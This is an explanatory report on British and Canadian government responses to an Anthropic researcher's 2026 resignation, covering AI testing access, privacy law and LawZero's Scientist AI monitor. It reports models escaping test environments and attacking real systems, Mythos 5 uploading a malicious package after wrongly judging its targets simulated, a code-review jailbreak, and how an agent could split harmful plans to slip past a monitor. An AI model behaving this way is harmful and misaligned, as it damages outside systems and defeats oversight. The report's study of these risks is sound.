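# How the UK, Canada and other governments responded to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

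## The resignation and why it concerned governments outside the United States

On Tuesday 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, resigned in a series of posts on X. He accused Anthropic and his previous employer, ChatGPT maker OpenAI, of gambling with people's lives, and said he was leaving the industry. The British and Canadian governments first responded the next day. By 30 November the British prime minister was calling for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain intends to pursue this agreement in 2027, when it holds the G20 presidency.

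Governments had reasons besides Coxon's resignation to discuss AI risk. AI systems had broken into outside companies' computers over the summer, and other senior people in the industry had issued warnings. Some of the plans that governments announced that autumn predated his posts. A minister who spoke about AI risk in September 2026 was therefore not necessarily responding to Coxon.

### What Coxon said

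Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He worked first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. His main accusation was that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability at virtually all intellectual tasks. "Self-improving" refers to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI with less and less human involvement. An essay from the Anthropic Institute, which Lawfare discusses, describes the end point as a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and says AI has not reached it. The worry is that each round speeds up the next, while the people who would have to catch mistakes understand less and less of what they are checking.

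Coxon blamed OpenAI and Anthropic for different things. He said OpenAI's staff had not taken in how much was at stake. Anthropic's staff had, but they expected no competitor to behave responsibly and concluded that they must get there first. NDTV quotes him calling this "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (Slack is an office chat program). He thought private companies should not decide alone to take such a gamble. He called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure around it but, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, not fake. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) adds his view that no company can responsibly build AI that surpasses humans unless governments intervene or the developers slow down together, which was in effect a request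 to governments.

Coxon's most widely repeated statement was about his colleagues' views. He said that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he added that executives tone down in the press the fears they express in private.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called him a whistleblower, but he told the outlet that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would, saying "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) summarises a WIRED interview in which he called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" of his two employers. He suggested that the two companies start by coordinating limits on recursive self-improvement, with wider international agreements perhaps to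 follow. He also told CNN that AI does not yet threaten civilisation. His statements gave officials a prediction about a whole industry rather than a particular breach to investigate.

Critics of both companies usually reply that predictions of doom raise valuations and invite regulation that suits the incumbents. The timing made this suspicion natural, since Anthropic was reportedly aiming to list its shares in mid-October at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. However, Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. He still holds equity in OpenAI, so he keeps part of the financial motive.

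By 9 September, Coxon's resignation post had more than 115 million views, according to Axios. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives 6.1 million for Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with the warning that "the world is in peril", reached roughly one million in 48 hours. Lichtenberg explains the difference partly by the American public having turned against data centres since Leike's post, and partly by repetition, which can spread a belief whether or not it is true. The view count helps to explain why politicians felt they had to say something, but neither explanation makes it evidence that Coxon is more right than Leike was.

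### The replies from inside Anthropic

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded publicly that Coxon was correct. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment ...", and that it was not clearly on track to have one. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reports that he considered the risk from current models low and was worried about superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement. This distinction matters for policy because it means that, in his view, there was still a danger to prevent.

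Two more of the company's safety researchers backed the account. Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that concern rises with seniority, and that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Joe Benton called Coxon's description "broadly accurate". Coxon's colleagues therefore support his claim about what the people building AI believe, at least for Anthropic. Hubinger's 10 per cent is one expert's judgement, with no published calculation that an outsider could check. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) sets it beside a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts. The typical machine-learning researcher in that survey gave a 5 per cent chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 per cent when the question was about losing control of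 advanced systems. The survey's questions had no ten-year limit, so its 10 per cent is not directly comparable with Hubinger's.

Anthropic did not dispute the danger. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports a spokesperson's statement that the company had always been open about "unprecedented risks" and had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. The company cited its tests for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and biology, and its responsible scaling policy, which sets out when it should slow development or strengthen safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic had removed from its safety charter a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, arguing that pausing alone would let less cautious rivals take the lead.

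The spokesperson also said the world would benefit if the industry adopted a "lawful, verifiable way to work together to pace how we release powerful models". "Lawful" is presumably there because competitors who agree to hold back products risk breaking competition law. "Verifiable" echoes the Anthropic Institute's essay, which said the company would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so and outsiders could confirm it. Anthropic and Coxon therefore agreed that the race was a problem and that no single firm could end it, but they disagreed about whether to keep building in the meantime.

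### The other events of those weeks

Coxon's posts followed a summer in which OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed security incidents involving their models. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a secure testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that AI researchers use to share their work. Anthropic then reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. On 9 September, the day after the resignation, Anthropic published a fuller assessment, which by then covered four incidents. Gonzales recounts that in one of them, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The Claude models were running without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products, and a configuration error had connected their tests to the open internet.

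In late July, before Coxon resigned, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development. OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August. A few days before the resignation, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" and wrote that international coordination should become a top priority for governments. Coxon's message overlapped heavily with what the companies' own leaders were already saying, so governments could respond to either without choosing between them.

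### Much at stake and little leverage

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Both companies that Coxon accused build their frontier models in the United States, where no federal law regulates AI models. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) notes that the Trump administration was resisting attempts to control the technology. If the event that Hubinger gave a one-in-ten chance happened, it would kill people in Britain and Canada as well as in the United States. But the British and Canadian parliaments cannot order an American company to stop training a model in the United States.

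Governments outside the United States can regulate what companies sell in their markets. How much leverage this gives them depends on whether the companies need those markets more than the countries need the products, and an episode three months earlier had suggested that their leverage was limited.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. At 5:21pm Washington time on 12 June, it received an export control directive from the US government. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026), the order required Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not quickly build a system to sort users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models remained available.

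The US government cited national security as its reason for the order. Someone had found a jailbreak, a way of manipulating a model into producing what its safeguards should block. According to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*, the jailbreak consisted of asking the model to read code and identify its flaws. Anthropic objected that rival models could do the same and that cybersecurity defenders do it routinely. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter against the order, and export specialists doubted that the order was lawful, since customers use a model remotely and nobody ships it abroad.

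Anthropic had also quarrelled with the Pentagon, refusing to let it use Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had labelled the company a "supply chain risk". A federal judge found that the US government's measures in that dispute looked designed to punish Anthropic. It is uncertain whether the June order had the same motive. Whatever the motive, British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers that had built Fable 5 into their work lost it without warning, and the country had no frontier model of its own. The British government had set up a £500 million fund for domestic AI developers, but Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm, judged that no domestic model could compete with the two that had become unavailable.

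Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, reportedly tried to get the access back. The Next Web describes a weekend of lobbying at the White House for a British exemption, but a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one. That claim comes second-hand from one unnamed person, so it is weak evidence of what Washington told London. On the Monday, Anthropic's representatives were in Washington to negotiate with the Commerce Department, and insiders expected Trump to lift the restriction for all countries rather than exempt any one of them.

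The dispute carried over into that week's summit of the G7, a forum of seven large advanced economies, at Évian-les-Bains in France. There Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis, when he ran the country's central bank. He warned of "model risk", the danger to a whole system when critical infrastructure depends on a single provider. The comparison fits the dependence on one provider better than it fits the cause of the shutdown. Banks failed in 2008 because of what was on their own books, whereas Fable 5 was working when a government had it switched off. A second supplier would have helped in June, since other American models stayed available, but would not protect against a broader order from the same government.

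By September the argument over access was about a newer model, Mythos 5.1. The AI Security Institute, the British body that tests frontier models, did not receive it before its release. The British government was also awkwardly close to Anthropic. Matt Clifford, who wrote the Starmer government's plan for AI, had taken a full-time job at the company. On 7 September, after MPs complained of a possible conflict of interest, he announced that he would step down as chair of a government research agency.

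Starmer had left office by the time Coxon's posts appeared, and Andy Burnham was prime minister. The minister for AI was Kanishka Narayan, who had held the same brief in June. Narayan had said during the shutdown that the central question for Britain's national security and defence was one of "our AI capability", a concern about having too little of the technology. In Canada, Carney was still prime minister. Evan Solomon, a former broadcaster, was his minister for AI. Carney had appointed him in May 2025 as the first person to hold that post.

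## 9 September: Burnham's answer in the House of Commons

At Prime Minister's Questions the day after Coxon resigned, Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham about a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the AI Security Institute. Burnham said Davey was "absolutely right that AI poses risks to our national security", but added that AI "could be the source of solutions to keeping us safer". He said that giving Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, a seat at the Cabinet table had "lifted the level of the conversation about artificial intelligence within government", and he invited MPs from every party to join that conversation.

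Davey asked about access to a model for testing. The Press Association's account, in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, covers the exchange alongside Coxon's posts and Hubinger's estimate of the risk, which had appeared on X earlier that day. Its quotations from the chamber mention neither researcher, but it paraphrases Davey's question, so he may have mentioned Coxon.

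Burnham also conceded much less than Coxon had claimed. In the reported exchange, he neither accepted nor disputed Coxon's prediction that AI could kill everyone. A risk to national security can mean a cyberattack on a hospital, and British ministers had been warning about AI and cyberattacks since the spring. The one measure Burnham cited, Narayan's attendance at Cabinet, had been in place since July.

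MPs had little chance to press him further. The Spectator Australia's *Andy Burnham resembled an extreme train enthusiast at PMQs* (2026) points out that this was only his second Prime Minister's Questions, and his last for five weeks because of the party conferences. During those five weeks, the White House's part in the dispute became public, and the two governments then settled the dispute.

### How the institute tests models

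Rishi Sunak set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023, when he was prime minister. Much of its work is pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders examine a model before the company releases it. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute mainly evaluates general-purpose language models in several areas that matter for security, including cyberattacks, and also examines how well the models' safeguards work. Some of the models it tests are open-source, so anyone can download them without permission, but AISI needs permission to test unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

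In some tests, the institute tries to defeat a model's safeguards. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times feature, describes four of the institute's experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. They asked for the ingredients in various ways, and when the chatbot refused, they used a custom algorithm. If the experts succeed, the developer can learn of the weakness before criminals find it.

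In other tests, the institute removes some of the safeguards itself, because a model that keeps refusing reveals little about what it can do. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, explains that its cyber tests give models access to the open internet and switch off some safety filters. The report describes a test that went wrong, in which the institute set AI agents a cybersecurity challenge and ran it 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering what had happened.

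One of the models involved was Anthropic's Mythos 5. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that it had attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people would install. When the researchers recreated the test in simulation, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated too, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Without access, Britain might not learn of such behaviour, since a developer might not find it or publish it. The finding also shows that the tests themselves carry risks.

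The institute depends on the developers for all of this. Leading companies have voluntarily let it test their models before release (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). On 20 May, an MP asked Narayan in the Commons how the government would "move beyond non-binding agreements" to standards that it could enforce (Parallel Parliament, 2026, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*). Narayan began his reply with the regulations that already apply to AI "at the point of use" and new powers to make chatbots comply with rules on illegal content. Those rules apply once people in Britain are using a product, and they give ministers no right to examine a model beforehand. A developer can legally refuse to submit a model, and the institute cannot delay its release.

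### The model that the institute did not receive

The institute had good access earlier in the year. Anthropic announced the first Mythos model in April, and its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws alarmed governments. In *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats*, two British ministers, Kendall and Jarvis (2026), told business leaders that such work had previously required rare expertise. Finance ministers and central bankers held crisis meetings about the model. On 16 June a minister assured the House of Lords that the institute had examined both Mythos and Fable before release, which few other organisations had been able to do, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The June shutdown had begun four days before the minister spoke, so early access for testers had not stopped British users from losing the models.

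Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without submitting it to the institute. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the British testers. The model is for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and Anthropic offers it only to approved organisations because it has looser safeguards than the company's public products. Anthropic said in its announcement that it was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to let in more partners, in the US and abroad, as quickly as possible.

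This described who could use the model but did not explain why the institute, which had tested its predecessors, could not. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that similar American organisations did get access, and that the episode raised fears of a "protectionist" trend among US developers. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes a British fear that only Washington would get to review frontier models. The Trump administration had declined to publish its own AI security framework, so outsiders could not easily judge how well an American review would replace a British one.

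On 9 September Anthropic appeared to have simply refused. But on 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and its stated purpose was to secure American systems before partners received the models. According to Stan, Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, though the company declined to comment.

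A senior US official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with the institute's testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in early September, before the model's public release. Both could be true if American testers had finished with Astra first and left the British enough time. Officials may also have applied the policy unevenly, or the senior official may have presented a recent decision as an old one. The reports do not establish when the White House first made its request, so it is unclear how far the decision on Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's own.

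The problem then seemed to spread on 22 September, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) linked the White House request to these launches and called it the institute's second blow of the month.

The Straits Times article *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that the US administration had dropped its request, leaving American developers free to share models with the institute before release. Narayan confirmed the next day that the institute would keep its early access. According to the Telegraph, he had lobbied for the change. He partly credited a recent summit where King Charles had brought together ministers and technology executives.

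Narayan said he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models. But when Bloomberg asked whether the deal would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, reports no new legal guarantee. The settlement restored the old arrangement, in which access depends on the developers' consent and, as September had shown, on the White House not objecting.

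### The case for voluntary testing, and its limits

In a statement on 9 September, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said Britain had "the best-funded, best-resourced security institute globally", which continued to work closely with Anthropic and other companies. The spokesperson added that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, "only last week", and said that the risks "do not stop at national borders" and no country could tackle them alone. The statement did not mention Coxon or Mythos 5.1.

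Each of these claims is reasonably well supported. Bloomberg also describes the institute as the best-funded government-backed body of its kind, and Astra was a serious test case, since OpenAI rates the model's cybersecurity capability as "critical". But the institute's budget does not entitle it to access any model, and it tested Astra because OpenAI allowed it to. The spokesperson cited Astra in response to a story about a different company withholding a model.

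Critics of voluntary testing worry that a developer has most reason to decline a test when the results might embarrass or delay it. There is no sign that Anthropic was hiding a flaw in Mythos 5.1, which it had given to American organisations. On 9 September it also promised to give "wide-ranging access" to another institute, which had reviewed the security incidents at OpenAI. However, voluntary testing lets a developer exclude an examiner, and the British public had no say in Anthropic's choice.

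Parliament could partly address this by making testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. A developer would then have to weigh access to the British market against the inconvenience of testing. That could work for a product on general sale, but it would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering to British customers. If the White House told a company to wait while British law required it to submit a model for testing, the June shutdown suggests that the company would obey the White House, and the likeliest result would be a late release in Britain.

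Pre-deployment testing also does little to address the danger Coxon described, recursive self-improvement, because a company can use a model to develop its successor long before releasing it. The institute can usefully measure how good a submitted model is at such work, but by then the company may already be using it for that purpose. Davey's question was about Anthropic's failure to hand over Mythos 5.1 on time, and a timely handover would not have resolved Coxon's complaint.

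MPs encountered this limit in the autumn. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had examined Anthropic's internal data and found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report, and on 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, asked for the full version.

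Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) said the missing passages were commercially sensitive and that releasing them could speed up other developers. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. She also said Anthropic greatly valued its work with the AI Security Institute. Byrne (2026) replied under the same title that day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Confidential disclosure would answer White's point about competitors if the committee could keep the contents secret. Byrne also told White that her reasoning reinforced concerns that the companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

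### Complaints from MPs before the resignation

Parliament was already asking about AI safety, and about Anthropic, before Coxon posted. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what such an incident meant for Britain's safety framework and whether companies had to report one. She also asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or the government was considering "additional statutory requirements". Davey's question five days later was about the same issue, though Onwurah had raised it because of OpenAI. She asked for a reply by 18 September.

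Three days after Onwurah's letter, Byrne complained to Henry de Zoete, the director of the AI Security Institute, in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026). He said his committee had asked in July to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI, business and the workforce. The institute had taken almost two months to respond, then offered a date when MPs would be away for the party conferences. This was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament", he wrote. His complaint was about scheduling, not extinction or Anthropic, but it shows that the institute ministers held up as a world leader was slow to make time for the MPs who scrutinise the government. By late November its directors were writing to the prime minister, in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

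The second half of Onwurah's letter concerned Matt Clifford, who chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science. Clifford had just become Anthropic's managing director of international affairs, responsible for the company's dealings with governments outside North America. He planned to keep the ARIA chair. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest", because ARIA spends public money on research, much of it involving AI.

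ARIA was also an Anthropic customer. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that the agency held a commercial licence, and that the business department had reviewed and approved Clifford's double role. He was to step back from any ARIA business that could create a conflict. Anthropic said he could not see ARIA's commercial discussions with it, which ARIA's executives handled separately. These safeguards might have been enough to stop him from influencing a contract, but they were less suited to the broader worry that someone with inside knowledge of the government's thinking on AI could use it on behalf of a company the government may want to regulate.

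Clifford announced on 7 September that he was leaving ARIA, saying he did not want his new job to distract from the agency's work. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Nobody has alleged that he did anything improper, but the appointment was more awkward for the government because he had helped to build the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister, has also taken a role at Anthropic.

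Onwurah welcomed Clifford's decision to leave and asked to see the government's conflict-of-interest assessments. The Secretary of State asked him to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor, so Clifford, Anthropic's envoy to foreign governments, was still chairing a British public agency when Davey questioned Burnham about the company.

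## 9 to 17 September: Canada's minister says solutions exist

Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, was in Edmonton on 9 September to launch a programme to improve Canadians' understanding of AI, and also spoke to reporters about the resignation. According to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says solutions exist* (2026), he said the government was closely following the situation at Anthropic. He added that such warnings were not new, that there were "real concerns" about AI's negative consequences, and that regulatory and technical solutions to its dangers existed.

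Solomon's statement was a direct response to Coxon, unlike Burnham's answer in London that day. But "negative consequences" could mean fraud or lost jobs as easily as extinction, and Solomon is not reported to have said whether he believed Coxon's prediction. He faced less pressure than Burnham because Canada's Parliament was still on its summer break, so no opposition leader could question him there. The Canadian Press report quotes no opposition politician.

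The solutions Solomon named were the government's privacy legislation, its spending on AI safety, the work of the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and cooperation with other countries. All were under way before Coxon resigned.

### The privacy bill and its regulator

For regulation, Solomon pointed to his privacy legislation, Bill C-36, which he had tabled on 15 June. "We're establishing a new regulator", he said, with "the power to hold these big companies to account". The bill would replace the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, which has governed how Canadian businesses handle personal data since 2001. It is the Liberal government's third attempt at this reform, according to *Ottawa to introduce privacy, clean drinking water legislation this week* (Karadeglija, 2026).

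The bill would recognise privacy as a fundamental right and set higher standards for handling children's data (The Canadian Press, *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children’s data, right to request deletion*, 2026). People could ask a company to delete the data it holds about them. They would also gain rights over automated decisions, such as a bank's software refusing someone a loan.

Reports differ on the maximum penalty. Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) gives $25 million or 5 per cent of global revenue (sums in this section are in Canadian dollars unless marked otherwise). Rijo's *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (2026) gives $10 million or 3 per cent. Both may be right, because the government's previous privacy bill had a lower maximum for administrative penalties than for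 offences. For a large AI company, the percentage matters far more than the fixed sum, since 5 per cent of $10 billion in revenue is $500 million.

These powers would be much stronger than Canada's current ones. The Privacy Commissioner, who enforces the current law, can investigate a company and recommend changes but cannot fine it. On personal data, Solomon was therefore right that the new regulator could hold large companies to account.

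Very little of this applies to the development of frontier models. A developer that trains a model on Canadians' personal information would have to follow the rules on that information, and a business that used the model to make decisions about people would have duties towards them. But the danger Coxon described does not depend on anyone's personal data. A company could comply with every privacy rule in Canada and still use its models to build more capable ones, and privacy law gives a regulator no obvious ground for stopping it.

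The bill was also far from taking effect. Rijo reported on 19 September that it was still waiting for Parliament's autumn session. Parliament Audit cites an estimate by Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, that the bill would come into force in about 2030. On that estimate, the regulator would start work around the end of the decade, by which time Coxon had said his colleagues feared AI could kill everyone.

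Canada had earlier considered a law on AI itself, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which Justin Trudeau's government introduced in June 2022 in the same bill as a previous version of the privacy reform. The act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, and the government later proposed extending it to general-purpose models. Critics complained that it left its most important terms to be defined later and that its enforcer would sit inside the minister's own department. The bill lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Even if it had passed, the act would probably not have covered a model still in training in California, because it would have applied to systems that companies offered in Canada.

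C-36 has led to a similar dispute about independence. The bill would move enforcement of private-sector privacy law from the Privacy Commissioner to a new Digital Safety Commission, whose members the Cabinet would appoint. OpenMedia, a Canadian digital rights group, objects on its campaign page *Fix Bill C-36* that the commission would report to Solomon, who is also responsible for attracting foreign AI investors. OpenMedia supports the bill's new privacy rights but wants the existing commissioner to enforce them.

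Global News' *How the federal government's proposed digital regulator would work* reported that experts were divided over having a single powerful regulator for online safety and privacy. One body could deal with a harmful product without first settling whether the harm was a privacy matter. But OpenMedia has identified a real conflict of interest, which would become more serious if Canada later asked the same commission to supervise frontier developers, because the minister would then be courting companies that his regulator might have to stop.

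### The Canadian AI Safety Institute

Solomon's claim about spending on AI safety rests partly on the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The institute received $50 million in the recent national AI strategy, according to The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026). The government had launched it in November 2024 with a budget of $50 million over five years, so it is unclear how much of the strategy's $50 million is new.

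The institute is part of the federal innovation department. BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* reports that scientists at CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, help lead its research. The institute pledged the $1 million to a British-led alignment project, an example of the international cooperation that Solomon mentioned. According to Government of Canada (2025), the project offers researchers grants of up to $1.8 million, dedicated computing power, and investment from private funders for those planning a commercial product. Bengio sits on the project's advisory board.

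This is useful work on a problem that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger had just said his company did not yet know how to solve for superintelligence. But Canada's contribution is small, as $1 million would not pay for one of the project's largest grants. The institute is also a research body, so it cannot require developers to act on its findings.

### LawZero and the Scientist AI

The largest sum went to LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that Bengio founded in June 2025. On 16 September, at the ALL IN conference in Montreal, Canada and Germany announced that they would give it up to $300 million. Bengio shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the research on neural networks that made modern AI possible, and is now one of the best-known scientists warning about AI's dangers.

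The announcement came eight days after Coxon resigned but was not a response to him. Solomon and his German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger, had signed a declaration on AI cooperation at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). Five days later, Solomon said in New Delhi that Canada had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" of LawZero. Hemmadi's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* (2026) adds that the non-profit was then starting a campaign to raise money and grow to more than 200 staff.

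LawZero needed the money. It started with 15 staff and US$30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). That money would have lasted until the end of 2026, although LawZero has since won other grants. The new funding will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada, which two Canadian data centre companies will help provide. LawZero (2026) calls the funding "a commitment of up to $300M" in the headline of its release, so the final amount could be smaller.

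#### How it is meant to work

Most leading AI companies are building agents, which are systems that pursue a goal on their own. An agent told to fix a piece of software may read files, write code and run it without anyone approving each step. Bengio worries that a sufficiently capable agent could deceive people or resist being switched off, because both can help it reach almost any goal.

LawZero's Scientist AI is supposed to avoid this by having no goals of its own. It would answer questions about the world with evidence and leave any action to others. *ALL IN 2026* (Fortin, 2026) reports that LawZero also hopes to use it as a guardrail for other advanced models and to help with scientific discovery.

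Bengio and colleagues set out the design in a February 2025 paper. The design has two main parts. The first generates theories that could explain the data it has seen. The second answers questions using what each theory implies, giving more weight to theories that fit the data better. The answer is a probability, so it can convey uncertainty.

For example, suppose an AI agent asks to copy a company's files to an outside server. The Scientist AI considers two explanations. There is an 80 per cent chance that the agent is making a routine backup, with a 1 per cent chance of harm, and a 20 per cent chance that it is stealing the files, with a 90 per cent chance of harm. The overall chance of harm is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.9, or about 19 per cent. A monitor that relied only on the more likely explanation would put the chance at 1 per cent and allow the copying.

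As a guardrail, the system would make this kind of estimate for each action an agent proposed, and block any whose chance of harm exceeded a set threshold. With a threshold of 5 per cent, it would block the copying.

Anthropic's security incidents suggest where this could help. Mythos 5 had attacked real systems after concluding, on bad grounds, that they were simulated. A monitor with no task to complete would have had no incentive to reach that conclusion. If it could recognise the attack, it should have stopped it even if there was only a modest chance that the targets were real.

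#### What LawZero has shown, and the doubts

The Scientist AI is still a research programme. In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources, and said these would be essential to training and evaluating "core components" of the system at scale. The September funding is for the next phase of development. Neither announcement includes a result showing that a finished system has stopped a frontier agent from doing harm, which a government would want to see before calling it a solution.

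Some doubts about this approach predate LawZero. In 2016 the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that AI systems limited to answering questions would lose out to agents. Agents are more useful to customers because nobody has to carry out their advice, and they can learn better by choosing which information to seek. The spread of AI agents since then fits his prediction. Using the Scientist AI as a guardrail partly answers the objection because companies could keep their agents, but checking each action would add cost and delay.

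Another difficulty is getting a model's answers to match the information it has learned. In a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described how training could teach a system to give the answers a human checker would believe, even when the checker is wrong. This matters most for a monitor of superhuman agents, because people cannot tell whether its warnings are right. LawZero emphasises explanations and probabilities to try to avoid this problem, but experiments will have to settle whether that works at scale.

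If a guardrail allows any action with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, and agents take a million actions a day, it could let through as many as 100 harmful actions a day even if every estimate is accurate. A lower threshold would block more harmless work. An agent could also divide a harmful plan into steps that each look harmless, so the monitor would have to assess whole sequences of actions.

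Neither Canada nor Germany can make an American company install a guardrail, least of all on models that the company uses only inside its own laboratory. If the Scientist AI worked and was cheap, developers might adopt it voluntarily, and governments would have something specific to demand of those that did not. This seems to be the best argument for the spending, because it could give countries without a leading AI company some influence over those that have one.

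Solomon also made an industrial case for the investment. *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) quotes him saying that it would help to ensure that the next generation of AI is built "safely, responsibly, and on Canadian terms". The appeal of Canadian terms is easy to see after the June shutdown of Anthropic's models. LawZero has said that it is a non-profit so that it is insulated from "market and government pressures". Two governments are now among its largest backers, which will test its insulation from government pressure.

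### Solomon's answers in Montreal

At the conference on 16 September, someone asked Solomon whether he believed AI posed an existential risk. He did not answer directly. "We take all the risks seriously", he said, and repeated that such warnings were not new. He said he was not discounting their seriousness and that "we've already taken a lot of action", citing the Canadian AI Safety Institute and its $50 million.

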